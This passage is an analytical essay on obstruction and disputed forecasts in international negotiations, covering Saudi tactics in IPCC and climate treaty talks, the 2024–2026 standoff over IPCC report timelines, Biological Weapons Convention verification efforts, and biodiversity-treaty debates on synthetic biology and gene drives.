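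Oil-exporting states did better in the treaty talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol. A paragraph in a 1996 draft decision called the new assessment "a basis for urgent action". When the chair asked for a show of hands, more than 100 countries supported the paragraph and 11 objected, most of them members of the oil exporters' organisation, OPEC. The 11 objections were enough to get the paragraph dropped, because Saudi Arabia and its allies had refused any majority rule for such decisions a few years earlier. The paragraph would have passed under the seven-eighths majority that critics have proposed, since at least 90% of those who raised a hand supported it.

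Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol the next year anyway. It is hard to say whether a stronger endorsement of the science would have produced deeper cuts.

### The refusal to "welcome" the 1.5°C report

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they asked the IPCC to compare the effects of 1.5°C and 2°C of warming. At the October 2018 session to approve the report's summary, Saudi Arabia asked for a general statement on gaps in knowledge. Saint Lucia, a small island state, objected that the report was based on a survey of 6,000 studies. Saudi Arabia and Egypt then spent hours opposing any mention of the national pledges made under the Paris Agreement, which the scientists who wrote the report wanted to compare with a 1.5°C limit. The final summary refers instead to "nationally stated mitigation ambition", and the two countries had their opposition recorded.

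In December, at the annual treaty conference in Katowice, Poland, most governments wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it, a weaker word in these talks, and the attempt to agree on a response failed. Ayman Shasly, who had been the chief Saudi negotiator, later told the website Carbon Brief that welcoming the report would be "giving legitimacy to some scientific report".

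The four countries could refuse to welcome the report without identifying an error in it. De Pryck and colleagues think the four feared that welcoming it would imply support for the 1.5°C target and for deeper emissions cuts. If so, they were objecting to what other governments might do with the forecast. Despite their refusal, the report drew worldwide attention to the case for faster cuts.

### The evidence that Saudi Arabia wanted no agreement

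A government can object to many sentences in a draft treaty and still want a treaty, so Depledge's 2008 study of Saudi Arabia did not base its charge of obstruction on any single objection. The study defined systematic obstructionism as sustained and aggressive use of such tactics against "the general thrust of the negotiation process". Showing this therefore requires evidence of a pattern across many subjects and years.

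Depledge and colleagues describe that pattern in their later review. Besides opposing any voting rule, Saudi delegates blocked proposals for workshops and technical studies on emissions from aircraft and ships. They even objected to letting the UN's aviation and shipping agencies speak at climate meetings. Longtime observers reported that the delegates often rejected whole texts without giving a reason. The researcher Morten Flisnes counted 45 acts of obstruction in open meetings from 2012 to 2018, though he counted a repeated speech the same as a veto. Blocking technical studies is the most telling of these tactics, because a government that wanted better evidence would have reason to support them.

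Oil and gas supply half of Saudi Arabia's national income and 70% of its export earnings, and the country has openly asked for compensation if climate policy reduces them. Luomi (2009), in *Bargaining in the Saudi bazaar*, identified four Saudi aims: protecting oil revenue, winning compensation, avoiding commitments and acquiring technology. Luomi still concluded that the ultimate aim was to prevent an agreement. But a country might obtain compensation and technology through an agreement, so some of what looks like obstruction may have been hard bargaining.

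Saudi Arabia's economic stake explains why it opposed emissions cuts, but not why its delegates disputed whether humans were warming the planet. The delegates bargained openly when they asked for compensation, but their doubts about the cause of warming were probably not the real reason for their position.

Scientific uncertainty is a better defence, at least for 1995. The IPCC wrote only that the balance of evidence "suggests" a human influence on climate, and Exxon's scientists had expected detection to become possible between 1995 and 2005. A government could reasonably have asked for cautious wording in Madrid. This defence weakened as the evidence grew. In 2001, after the IPCC had repeated its finding with more confidence, Saudi Arabia and its allies had a reference to the "implications" of the new assessment removed from a treaty decision and a mention of "scientific uncertainties"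 added. In 2009, after hackers published emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, a Saudi delegate reportedly said the emails suggested "no relationship whatsoever between human activities and climate change".

If Saudi Arabia had objected because the cause of warming was in doubt, its position should have softened as the doubt was resolved. In 2008 Depledge considered whether the country might be moving beyond obstruction, but fifteen years later Depledge and colleagues saw little sign of it. They are critics of the Saudi government, and they acknowledge that other states benefit from letting it object on their behalf.

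### From the cause of warming to the cost of cuts

As evidence of human influence on the climate grew, the disputes shifted from the science to what governments should do. In the 1990s and 2000s, delegates to the IPCC argued mainly about its volume on physical science. During the most recent assessment, finished in 2023, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded 97 Saudi interventions on the physical science summary and 145 on the summary about cutting emissions. The table gives examples of Saudi requests during that assessment and in the treaty talks that followed.

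| Subject | Saudi request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of emissions, in the physical science summary | Remove references to fossil fuels | Removed |
| Present and future fossil fuel infrastructure | Add "unabated", meaning without technology to capture the emissions | Added |
| Forecast that ending fossil fuel subsidies would cut emissions by 1–10% by 2030 | Delete the forecast | Kept, with a mention of "adverse distributional impacts" |
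| Treaty decision calling the assessment the "most comprehensive and robust" | Weaken the phrase | Changed to "more comprehensive and robust" than the previous one |

China and India supported the last request. Governments have also begun to dispute when the next reports should appear.

Arguments about cost dated back to at least 1989, when an Exxon strategy memo, quoted in a Senate Budget Committee document, advised the company to put more emphasis on "costs/political realities". In 1998 the petroleum institute's group instead shifted its emphasis from cost to science, because the cost argument was failing. Opponents seem to have used whichever objection was most persuasive at the time, and denying a human influence on the climate became less persuasive as the evidence accumulated.

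A rule against "unabated" fossil fuels lets producers go on selling oil and gas if someone captures the carbon dioxide, so predicting the rule's effect requires forecasting whether carbon capture will work cheaply and on a large scale. Saudi delegates repeatedly opposed statements about the technology's practical limits. In one session a delegate said that if the authors listed barriers to removing carbon dioxide from the air, they should also list barriers to solar power. That was a fair request, but the same delegation asked the authors to replace "will" with "is projected to" in findings based on climate models. If the government had simply distrusted uncertain forecasts, it would have wanted the same caution about carbon capture.

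## The dispute over when the IPCC will report

Governments failed at six meetings in a row, from January 2024 to October 2026, to agree when the IPCC should publish its next three main reports. They can argue over the dates without disputing anything the scientists might write. Many governments want all three reports before November 2028, when a review of climate action under the Paris Agreement ends. Others, with India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal, want two of the three in 2029.

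### Why November 2028 matters

Every five years, governments assess their collective progress on climate change in a review called the global stocktake, which is meant to guide their next emissions targets. They have promised to consider the "best available science" in these reviews. When the first stocktake ended in Dubai in 2023, governments invited the IPCC to consider how to "best align" its work with later ones.

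Carbon Brief's April 2026 *Q&A* on the standoff gives the timetable for the second global stocktake. Governments were to start collecting information in November 2026. A technical assessment was to follow from June 2027 to June 2028, and a political phase was to end at the annual climate conference in November 2028.

The IPCC's seventh assessment will have one report on physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on mitigation, or cutting emissions. A synthesis will follow by late 2029. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC scientists attended the workshops of the first stocktake and pushed back when governments made weak arguments. They could show that national pledges fell far short of the 1.5°C goal and that cutting emissions was relatively cheap. The finding on cost came from the mitigation report, one of the two that some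 governments now want published in 2029.

### Six meetings without a schedule

Governments agreed on a schedule for each of the first six IPCC assessments within two years of its start. The seventh began in July 2023 and still has no agreed schedule.

In Istanbul in January 2024, governments set the date of the synthesis report but not of the three reports it will summarise. In Sofia later that year, they considered a plan to finish all three between May and August 2028. Changemakr Asia's *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk* reports that most countries supported the plan, including EU members, the United States and most of the vulnerable developing countries. In Hangzhou in February 2025, governments agreed on outlines for the reports, but the meeting overran by more than 30 hours. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* reports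 that many small delegations had left before the final decisions.

In Lima in October 2025, the scientists who co-chair the three reports offered a compromise that would lengthen the government reviews, leave two months between approval sessions and move the last session to September 2028. Grenada called it "a compromise of a compromise" and said that most countries supported it, according to *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025), Earth Negotiations Bulletin's report from inside the closed talks. Saudi Arabia and India responded with schedules that ended in 2029. The meeting authorised another year of work and left the rest undecided. In Bangkok in March 2026, governments could not agree on how to prepare for the next attempt.

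That attempt was in Addis Ababa in October. Many saw the meeting as the last chance to fit the reports to the stocktake, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Governments narrowed seven options to four, but on the Friday evening the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the talks and called them a "profound disappointment". The session had run past its scheduled end, and many delegates from small island states and the least developed countries had to leave, as Varadhan (2026) reported in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*.

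The table gives the four options listed in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). Bomzan writes for the Third World Network, a group of campaigning organisations whose coverage leans towards the slower schedule. The last column shows how many reports would be ready before the stocktake ends.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation | Ready in time |
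|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

Option 3 follows submissions from Saudi Arabia and India, and Russia called it "ideal". Under every option, the physical science report would be out by May 2028, so the dispute is about the other two reports. No option would deliver either of them before the technical assessment closes in June 2028. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the climate treaty's secretariat, told Carbon Brief in April that it was "already kind of late", because governments that receive a long report near the end can say they have no time to consider it.

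### The 2027 budget

The dispute over dates nearly stopped the IPCC from working in 2027. Each yearly budget depends on how many meetings the schedule requires authors and governments to hold, so a government that dislikes the schedule has a reason to object to the budget. In Lima, Saudi Arabia objected to two paragraphs that took note of the forecast budgets for 2027 and 2028, and asked governments to delete them, arguing that they would prejudge the timeline. After a long argument, governments added a footnote instead.

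The IPCC was also short of money. It depends on voluntary contributions, and it had spent more than it received in both 2024 and 2025. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reports a projection that the panel's cash would run out by the end of 2028. But the more urgent problem after Addis Ababa was that, without an agreed budget, the secretariat could not spend the money it already had on author meetings or sessions of governments. Scientists working on the reports warned about both the funding and the timelines in an open letter, which Berwyn (2026) describes in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*.

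Governments resumed the session online at the start of December and agreed on a budget for 2027 early on 4 December, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks reports that the budget was only partial and that Skea called it a "severe compromise" to avoid a financial "precipice". More than 30 African countries had warned that poor electricity and internet connections would make it hard to take part. A negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten managed to.

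Governments put off the decision on the timeline until the next in-person session, in 2027 at the earliest. Skea had said that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments chose a schedule by the end of 2026, because the competing schedules begin to diverge during 2027. Scientists are still drafting, so options 1 and 4 may still be possible, but they leave little room for further delay.

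### The case for 2029

IPCC authors assess published research. Scientists in poorer countries find it harder to get their work into journals, so an early cut-off date leaves more of it out. Patricia Nying'uro, who coordinates Kenya's work with the IPCC, made this argument, and Kenya called a realistic timeline "a great equalizer". Governments also have to review the drafts, and a ministry with a handful of climate specialists would have to read three very long reports back to back while preparing for the treaty talks. Burundi added that vulnerable countries may build their adaptation plans on the IPCC's data, so a mistake made in haste could harm them. South Africa, Algeria, Zimbabwe and other countries had similar worries, and many of them are neither oil exporters nor large emitters.

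The faster schedule is also shorter than recent ones. By Carbon Brief's dates, the fifth assessment took six years from its start to its last working group report, and the sixth took six and a half. Option 1 would take five years and two months, and Option 3 exactly six years. The fourth took only five years and one month, but the amount of research to read has grown a great deal since 2007.

Another argument is about independence. Saudi Arabia said in Bangkok that the IPCC had a broader mandate than informing the stocktake, and that compressing its work to suit an outside calendar was "improper". India pointed out that even if the seventh assessment were ready in 2027, the eighth could not be ready for the following stocktake in 2033. This is a good point, because a five-year process and a seven-year one that finish in the same year will not do so again for 35 years. In 2017 the IPCC considered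 three ways to deal with the mismatch: shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing a special report for each stocktake. The group that studied the question could not agree on a recommendation.

### The case for 2028

Vanuatu opposed a delay, saying it would deprive countries of crucial information before important international meetings. Australia noted that countries with little climate science of their own rely on the IPCC to take part in such meetings. The Gambia expected a longer timeline to weaken climate ambition and the financing of developing countries.

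These governments also dispute that more time would help poorer countries. São Tomé and Príncipe said a longer cycle would put more strain on its government, and the Bahamas backed the original schedule despite having few scientists. IPCC authors are volunteers, and Joy Pereira, a co-chair of the mitigation report, warned that they could leave if the timeline were extended. Sweden said a longer timeline would also give them more literature to read. According to Climate Analytics (2025), supporters of the 2028 dates think dedicated help does more for inclusion than delay does. South Korea suggested training and wider use of research published outside journals.

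They also respond to the arguments about length and independence. On length, Luxembourg said the pandemic had delayed the sixth assessment, which makes it a poor standard, and Saint Kitts and Nevis said the seventh includes fewer special reports. On independence, Skea cited an IPCC rule that its sessions should be coordinated "to the extent possible" with related international meetings.

The worry about capacity is real, but it justifies extra staff and some extra weeks better than it justifies delaying the reports until 2029. The dispute itself has also hurt small delegations, because two of the six meetings continued after many of them had gone home. India's argument about 2033 is a stronger reason to redesign the cycle than to miss a stocktake that the reports can still be finished in time for.

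### How a forecast can arrive after the decision

A government that does not want a finding discussed at the November 2028 stocktake can try to delay the IPCC report containing it, without having to show that the finding is wrong. The stocktake has a fixed date, but the IPCC's schedule needs consensus, so the government can withhold its agreement to dates that would have the report ready in time. This attracts less attention than refusing to welcome a finished report, as four countries did in 2018.

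A government that called the schedule compressed at the beginning also has better reason to say so now. The schedule was comfortable in 2024 but is tight in 2026, partly because governments spent two years arguing about it.

The order of the reports also matters. Saudi Arabia and its allies accept the physical science report in time for the stocktake. The mitigation report, whose summary drew so many Saudi interventions last time, comes last in all four options. Saudi Arabia also still disputes content. In Bangkok it objected, with India's support, to an annex on a workshop about climate tipping points. Both countries also asked that every IPCC decision, including those on procedure, require consensus.

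If the IPCC missed the stocktake, governments would still have the previous assessment, the new physical science report, a special report on cities due in 2027, and yearly reports from the UN's environment programme on the gap between pledges and goals. Hare fears that weaker sources would also take the place of the missing reports. Goldberg expects that timely reports would put governments under "much higher pressure", but would not change the interests that decide climate politics. A delay could therefore have little effect on emissions, though nobody can measure that effect in advance.

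### What the record shows about motive

France complained after Bangkok of "attempts to arbitrarily slow down" the schedule. Climate Home News quoted three unnamed delegates at Hangzhou who thought that China and some other countries feared the findings would increase pressure on them to cut emissions. This is hearsay from one side of the argument. Saudi Arabia denied the charge at the November 2026 climate conference. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia defends stance on climate reports amid COP31 fight* (2026) quotes a statement that the kingdom was "not seeking to delay climate science", but does not give the kingdom's preferred date for the reports.

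De Pryck, who studies obstruction in the climate talks, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that there were legitimate comments about inclusivity. The same coalition can obstruct and raise legitimate concerns. Saudi Arabia's long record in the climate talks makes its motives easier to doubt than Kenya's, and Kenya's support makes the Saudi position look more respectable.

The Bangkok meeting is mixed evidence of deliberate delay. Skea had left the timeline off the agenda, but Saudi Arabia, India, Kenya and others insisted on discussing it at once, while many supporters of the 2028 dates preferred to wait until October. A government that only wanted to waste time would have accepted the wait. But several small island states had stayed away because they did not expect the subject to come up, which made the meeting a good time to press for a slower schedule.

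Outsiders have little official evidence about the dispute. By the end of the Bangkok meeting, governments had still not approved the IPCC's own reports of the three previous sessions. Germany and France wanted the reports to identify who had said what, and Saudi Arabia objected to naming countries. The most detailed public account is therefore the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's, which records what delegates said but not their instructions.

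In Lima, Russia suggested postponing the stocktake itself. That would give the authors more time and still deliver the evidence before the decision, so it should have appealed to a government concerned only about rushed science. It would also appeal to a government that wanted a later stocktake, so Russia's support for the idea does not show which motive it had.

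## Biological weapons checks and the definition of synthetic biology

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but gives governments no system for checking that others obey it. Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Opponents of regulation in these talks mostly accepted the danger and disputed whether inspections would reduce it, whereas opponents in the ozone and climate talks disputed forecasts of harm.

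In debates under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty for protecting nature, campaign groups used uncertainty to argue for restrictions rather than to delay them. They argued that too little was known about some genetic technologies to let anyone release them.

### Why biology is hard to inspect

Nuclear and chemical inspectors can compare the material that enters a plant with the material that leaves it, and ask about any difference. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) explains that this works badly for living organisms because they reproduce and die. A culture that doubles every hour grows about a thousandfold in ten hours if it has enough nutrients, so inspectors can learn little about today's stock from an accurate record of last week's.

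Equipment is no clearer a sign, because a company can grow microbes for a vaccine in the same kind of tank a weapons programme would use. The convention bans materials by their purpose, so an inspector has to judge what a laboratory intends to do with them.

### From the expert study to the protocol

Governments were asking for some form of verification before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. In 1991 they set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study the question from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group identified 21 possible measures, some off-site, such as declarations and the monitoring of scientific publications, and others on-site, such as interviews and sampling.

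In September 1993 VEREX concluded that some of the measures would help to strengthen the convention, according to CBW Events' *Fifth Session, third day* (2024). The experts did not promise that any measure would reliably expose a secret programme, but a special conference in 1994 acted on their finding and created the Ad Hoc Group to consider "possible verification measures" and draft proposals for a legally binding instrument.

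The group began work in 1995. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had put forward a complete compromise text. Under it, governments would declare their most relevant facilities, a new organisation would send staff to visit some of them, and any party could ask for an investigation if it suspected a breach.

In July the United States said that it could not support the draft and that further changes to the wording would not solve the problem. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiation stopped. This may not have been the only obstacle. Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian ambassador who was in Geneva for the last stages of the talks, recalled in 2024 that governments were still far apart on many fundamental issues. Because the talks stopped, it is not known whether governments could have settled those issues.

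### The three forecasts in dispute in 2001

The first American objection was that inspections would not catch cheating. A government could hide a small weapons programme in an undeclared laboratory, or in a legitimate one that had time to clean its equipment before an inspection. Other countries would then trust a favourable report that was little evidence of compliance.

One argument for the protocol's routine visits is that they give governments a reason to keep their declarations accurate and up to date. A cheating government would have to maintain false records that matched what visitors saw, which takes effort and involves more people who might talk. The visits could therefore deter some cheating even if inspectors seldom discovered any.

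The two sides were partly arguing about how much verification is enough, and experiments cannot settle that. CBW Events points out that doubling the money spent on verification does not double confidence that countries are complying. When the subject returned to Geneva in 2024, one delegation defined verification as the point "when you believe you have sufficient confidence" in the measures. Each government can decide for itself what is sufficient, just as DuPont could decide what counted as "credible" evidence about ozone when it promised to act on such evidence.

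The second objection was that visits would expose commercial and military secrets. PhRMA, the trade association of the large American drug companies, opposed routine visits. It was more willing to accept investigations of a specific suspicion, provided companies could control what inspectors saw. An inspector who took a sample could carry away a valuable strain of microbe that a company might have spent years developing. The American government also had research on defences against biological weapons that it did not want outsiders to study.

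Supporters replied that a host could protect its secrets through managed access, which lets it cover equipment, switch off screens and restrict sampling. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already worked this way. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had argued in 1981 for waiting on CFC rules, had supported that treaty. But a drug company's secrets are usually easier to carry away in a small sample than a chemical plant's, so drug companies had some reason to be more nervous. Everyone could also see why they would want to avoid visits, so it is hard to accuse them of hiding a motive.

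The objections about cheating and secrecy conflict. Inspectors who could open every freezer would catch more violations but also learn more secrets, and restricting their access to protect companies would let more violations go undetected. A government that raises both objections can reject a strict draft because it exposes secrets and a lenient one because it misses cheating. The position can still be sincere, because it may be that no level of access would catch enough cheating while protecting enough secrets. Negotiators could have tested it only if Washington had said how much of each risk it would accept.

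The third forecast was that biotechnology would eventually be able to produce agents missing from any list of dangerous microbes and toxins. The draft protocol used such lists to help decide which facilities governments had to declare. This forecast has held up better than the others; in August 2026 Meyer, by then chairing new talks, drew attention to recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. But the ban does not depend on a list, and governments can revise the lists they use for declarations. The forecast was therefore a better argument for revising the lists regularly than for rejecting inspections altogether.

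Governments have never run an inspection system under the convention, and they have not jointly examined the technical side of verification since VEREX reported in 1993. A government that doubts inspections would work can point to the lack of evidence, which partly results from the decision to stop negotiating.

### The working group of 2022 and Russia's objection

In 2022 the convention's members agreed to discuss verification again. They created a working group with 60 days of meetings over four years to consider seven subjects, from verification to the convention's finances. The group also had to recommend how to set up two new bodies, one to advise governments on science and technology and one to help poorer countries benefit from peaceful biology. The group decides by consensus and reports to a review conference in 2027.

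Many governments wanted to approve the two bodies early. By December 2024 they had a plan to do so at a special conference in 2025, while the working group continued with the harder subjects. Late on 12 December, Russia stopped the closed consultations on the plan. According to CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024), the argument was over whether one paragraph of the 2022 decision applied to two others. In practice, Russia's reading meant that the group had to finish its whole agenda before governments could set up either body.

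*Fifth Session closure* (CBW Events, 2024) describes Meyer's speech the next morning as the most furious its reporter had seen in international diplomacy. Meyer warned that if governments waited, the two bodies would "at best" be "born old". Nearly 40 speakers followed, and some asked why Russia had not raised the point earlier. By custom, nobody names in open session a state that has objected in private, so Belgium invited the objecting country to identify itself. The meeting ended without adopting even a procedural report. Thirty-nine countries, including the United States, later put their own reading of the 2022 decision in writing.

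Their reading has some support in the record. Guthrie, an independent analyst who writes the CBW Events reports, notes that the group's agreed timetable included days for the two bodies only in 2023 and 2024, which implied that governments expected to settle the basic details by then. But Iran told the same session that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, which publishes those reports. Treating the subjects as a package is a normal way to bargain. A government that cares most about verification, for example, might fear that others would lose interest once they had the bodies they wanted.

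Russia blocked the special conference with a procedural objection and did not have to dispute any forecast about biology. The timing weakens that objection, because the group had spent nearly two years working on a different assumption. The convention's rules allow a vote, so the members could in theory have held the conference anyway and voted, but they have never done so. Most governments hesitate to start voting because they might be in the minority next time.

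### What governments opposed in 2025 and 2026

Some later objections concerned the scope of the Biological Weapons Convention. In December 2025 Iran argued that any new biological development with a significant chemical aspect should fall outside that convention because the Chemical Weapons Convention would cover it. CBW Events pointed out that if members of the chemical treaty applied the same logic, developments that combined chemistry and biology would fall outside both treaties. This dispute over definitions has a practical effect because scientists increasingly work across the two fields.

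The United States tried to narrow the scope of verification. In February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), it proposed that future talks cover only Articles I and II, which contain the central ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many delegations objected. Some pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions, such as the ban on helping others acquire biological weapons. Others wanted the talks to cover Article X, which promises exchanges of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. A system that checked Article X could end up judging wealthy countries' export controls, which would give exporters a reason to resist it.

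Delegations also argued about the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", which governments had chosen in 2022 to avoid prejudging the result. Some now insisted that no effective verification system could be voluntary, while others thought that voluntary measures could support a binding core. A cheating government could decline a voluntary visit, but requiring every measure to be binding would exclude useful smaller steps that governments might accept sooner.

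By August 2026 the group had made considerable progress on paper. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that 93.5% of the draft text had at least informal agreement, compared with about 60% at the start of the February session. The figure is less reassuring than it looks. On the first day in August, delegations reopened several paragraphs that they had already accepted in informal talks, and every agreement depended on approval of the whole document. The chair had also set aside the most difficult questions:

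- what role consensus should have in the new bodies;
- what the convention's annual meeting may decide without waiting for a review conference;
- how the text should treat economic sanctions.

Export controls remained deeply contested and were closely tied to the argument about sanctions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some countries prioritise access to materials and expertise, while others want to keep the right to refuse transfers that might help a weapons programme. NTI is an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

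CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while a large majority broadly supported the draft. Ministers from the two countries met a week before the August session and promised closer cooperation, specifically mentioning the convention. But the United States also stood apart on several points. It alone spoke against letting donors outside the convention, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for poorer countries. It also asked governments to delete a reference to a set of Chinese-backed guidelines on the conduct of scientists, which it had supported in 2022. A change of government can explain a reversal like this without any plan to delay the talks, but the reversal delays them just as much.

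Even complete agreement on the draft would not create an inspection system. After 60 days of discussion, the draft proposes only another working group on verification, which would meet for about 20 days a year until the following review conference, or roughly 80 days in total.

The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN secretary-general António Guterres warned that biological weapons "could unleash a catastrophe from which the world never recovers" and that AI risked making the threat much worse, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026). Meyer had told delegates in August that they might have to find a way to put some decisions into effect at the 2027 review conference. Otherwise those measures might not take effect until the next one, in 2032.

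### The proposed science body

The convention's members formally review science and technology only at their conferences every five years. Many governments think this is too slow, and the science body is meant to advise them between conferences. The current design combines a large Review Group, open to experts from any member country, with a Reporting Committee of up to 25 people. Temporary groups could study particular subjects.

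In August the members agreed that the Review Group would report every year and that each review conference would receive a compilation of its reports. An annual schedule sets when each report is due, which would avoid the kind of dispute over timing that has troubled the IPCC.

The members had not agreed how the experts should reach their conclusions. Some delegations wanted consensus reports. Scientists can use "consensus" to mean broad agreement, but under the diplomatic rule a single expert could keep a finding out. Many of these delegations accepted a report that set out differing views. Such a report would stop one expert from suppressing a finding, though governments could still quote whichever view they preferred.

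The experts' independence was another concern. Member states would nominate the experts, who would nevertheless serve as individuals. In February, most delegations that discussed vacancies seemed to prefer that the body's chair choose replacements, because a government that could replace an expert could treat that person as its representative. Nobody will know how well these safeguards work until the body exists, and governments can create it only if they accept the rest of the package.

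### The American proposal to verify with AI

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would be "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to control biological weapons. This was a change from 2001, when the US government forecast that verification would fail. Trump's statement was also a forecast about a technology, and he did not explain how the system would work.

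CBW Events raised two doubts about using an AI system to check compliance. If countries shared the system, someone would have to decide whether to train it on classified information, which might then leak. A government accused of cheating would also have little reason to accept the result, since outsiders usually can't see how an AI system reached its answer. An AI system could compare declarations, purchases and satellite images faster than human analysts, but governments would still have to agree to supply the information and let someone check it.

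The proposal seems to have had little effect on the working group. The detailed account of the August 2026 session in CBW Events describes American objections to the draft's language on legally binding measures, to outside donors and to the conduct guidelines, but doesn't mention a plan for an AI system. A promise of better technology can speed up a treaty or delay it by giving governments a reason to wait, but there is no sign that the United States used the promise of an AI system to cause delay.

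### The 2016 definition of synthetic biology

Nearly every country belongs to the Convention on Biological Diversity, though the United States never ratified it. A separate agreement under the convention, the Cartagena Protocol, already covers living organisms modified with modern biotechnology, so when members began to discuss synthetic biology, they had to ask whether it was something new that needed its own rules.

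In December 2016, at a conference in Cancún, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity accepted an operational definition of synthetic biology as a starting point for discussion. It describes the field as "a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology" that combines science, technology and engineering to make it easier and faster to understand, design, make or modify genetic materials, living organisms and biological systems.

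Both sides can use the definition, since someone who thinks existing rules are sufficient can stress "further development" and someone who wants new ones can stress "new dimension". It also sets no clear boundary between ordinary genetic engineering and synthetic biology. This does little harm in a discussion, where a broad definition keeps new techniques on the agenda. It would matter a great deal in a binding rule, because a company would need to know whether its modified yeast was covered.

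### Who should look for coming developments

Members also disagreed about horizon scanning, the systematic search for technologies that may soon matter. In 2018 they agreed that the treaty needed regular scanning, monitoring and assessment of synthetic biology, and in 2022 they set up a group of experts from several disciplines to begin the work.

Supporters wanted warning before companies released an organism, since regulators who start after a release may be too late. Sceptics thought a treaty body would duplicate the work of national regulators and spend its time on products that might never exist. The choice of experts also matters, because scientists who work on a technology know it best but may have an interest in its success, while outsiders are more independent but may misjudge what is feasible.

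A scan produces forecasts, so a country that opposes future rules has some reason to oppose the scan. But a poor scan could do damage by presenting every laboratory experiment as an approaching danger, which gives countries that hope to benefit from biotechnology a reason to worry.

### The dispute over gene drives

The sharpest disagreement was over gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. An ordinary gene on one of a parent's two matching chromosomes passes to about half of the offspring. A common type of gene drive copies itself onto the other chromosome, so most of the offspring inherit it. If copying succeeds with probability *c*, the drive does no harm to its carriers and mating is random, its frequency *p* in the next generation is:

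p′ = p + c × p × (1 − p)

Suppose a drive starts at 1% of a mosquito population's genes and copying succeeds 90% of the time. It reaches about 2% after one generation, 12% after four and 94% after nine. Real drives may harm their carriers or meet resistance, so they can spread more slowly or disappear. Even so, some people have high hopes for the technology because researchers could release a few mosquitoes and, over time, reduce the number that carry malaria. Others fear it because researchers might be unable to recall a drive that turned out to be harmful.

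In 2016 well over a hundred campaign groups called for a moratorium on gene drives. They argued that nobody could predict how a gene drive would affect an ecosystem, or confine it to the country that had approved it. Supporters of the research replied that malaria was already killing hundreds of thousands of people a year, and that a general ban would keep scientists from finding out whether the technology was safe. Each side could also point to the harm that would follow if the other's forecast was wrong.

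The groups wanted better evidence before a release, but some of that evidence can come only from a release. Researchers can learn a good deal from cages and computer models about how a gene drive spreads, but less about how other species will respond when the mosquitoes disappear. A moratorium that lasts until the ecological effects are certain could therefore last forever, just as a demand for proof of harm can postpone a rule indefinitely. Uncertainty helped the opponents of inspections in 2001 and those who wanted to restrain a technology in this dispute, but appealing to it is not in itself bad faith.

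Governments did not adopt the moratorium. In 2018 they called for a precautionary approach, under which countries should consider a release only after a scientific risk assessment of each case. They also said that countries should, where appropriate, seek the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. This leaves much of the decision to national regulators, but it gives researchers a set of questions they can try to answer.

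### The emails of 2017 and the Yerevan conference

Between those two decisions, the members held an open online forum on synthetic biology. In December 2017 campaigners against gene drives published emails they had obtained from an American public university under freedom of information law. The emails showed that Emerging Ag, a communications firm with funding from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, had recruited scientists and other supporters of gene drive research to take part and had helped coordinate their contributions. The campaigners accused the firm of trying to manipulate a UN process. The participants defended their involvement as a legitimate contribution to a forum open to experts.

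Both sides had a point. Campaign groups also organise their supporters, and a scientist's argument is no worse because someone encouraged the scientist to post it. But governments may read a forum partly to learn how many experts share a view, and coordinated posts are poor evidence of that unless the participants disclose the coordination. The emails gave little evidence of whether the participants believed what they wrote, though many worked in the field and probably did.

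The latest conference of the convention's members ended in Yerevan, Armenia, on 31 October 2026. Governments adopted nearly 50 decisions, including ones on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Synthetic biology does not seem to have been a main point of dispute. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that the central disagreement was over money, and that countries approved all the major texts in a final meeting of nearly twelve hours.

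## Cyber norms negotiated without agreed terms

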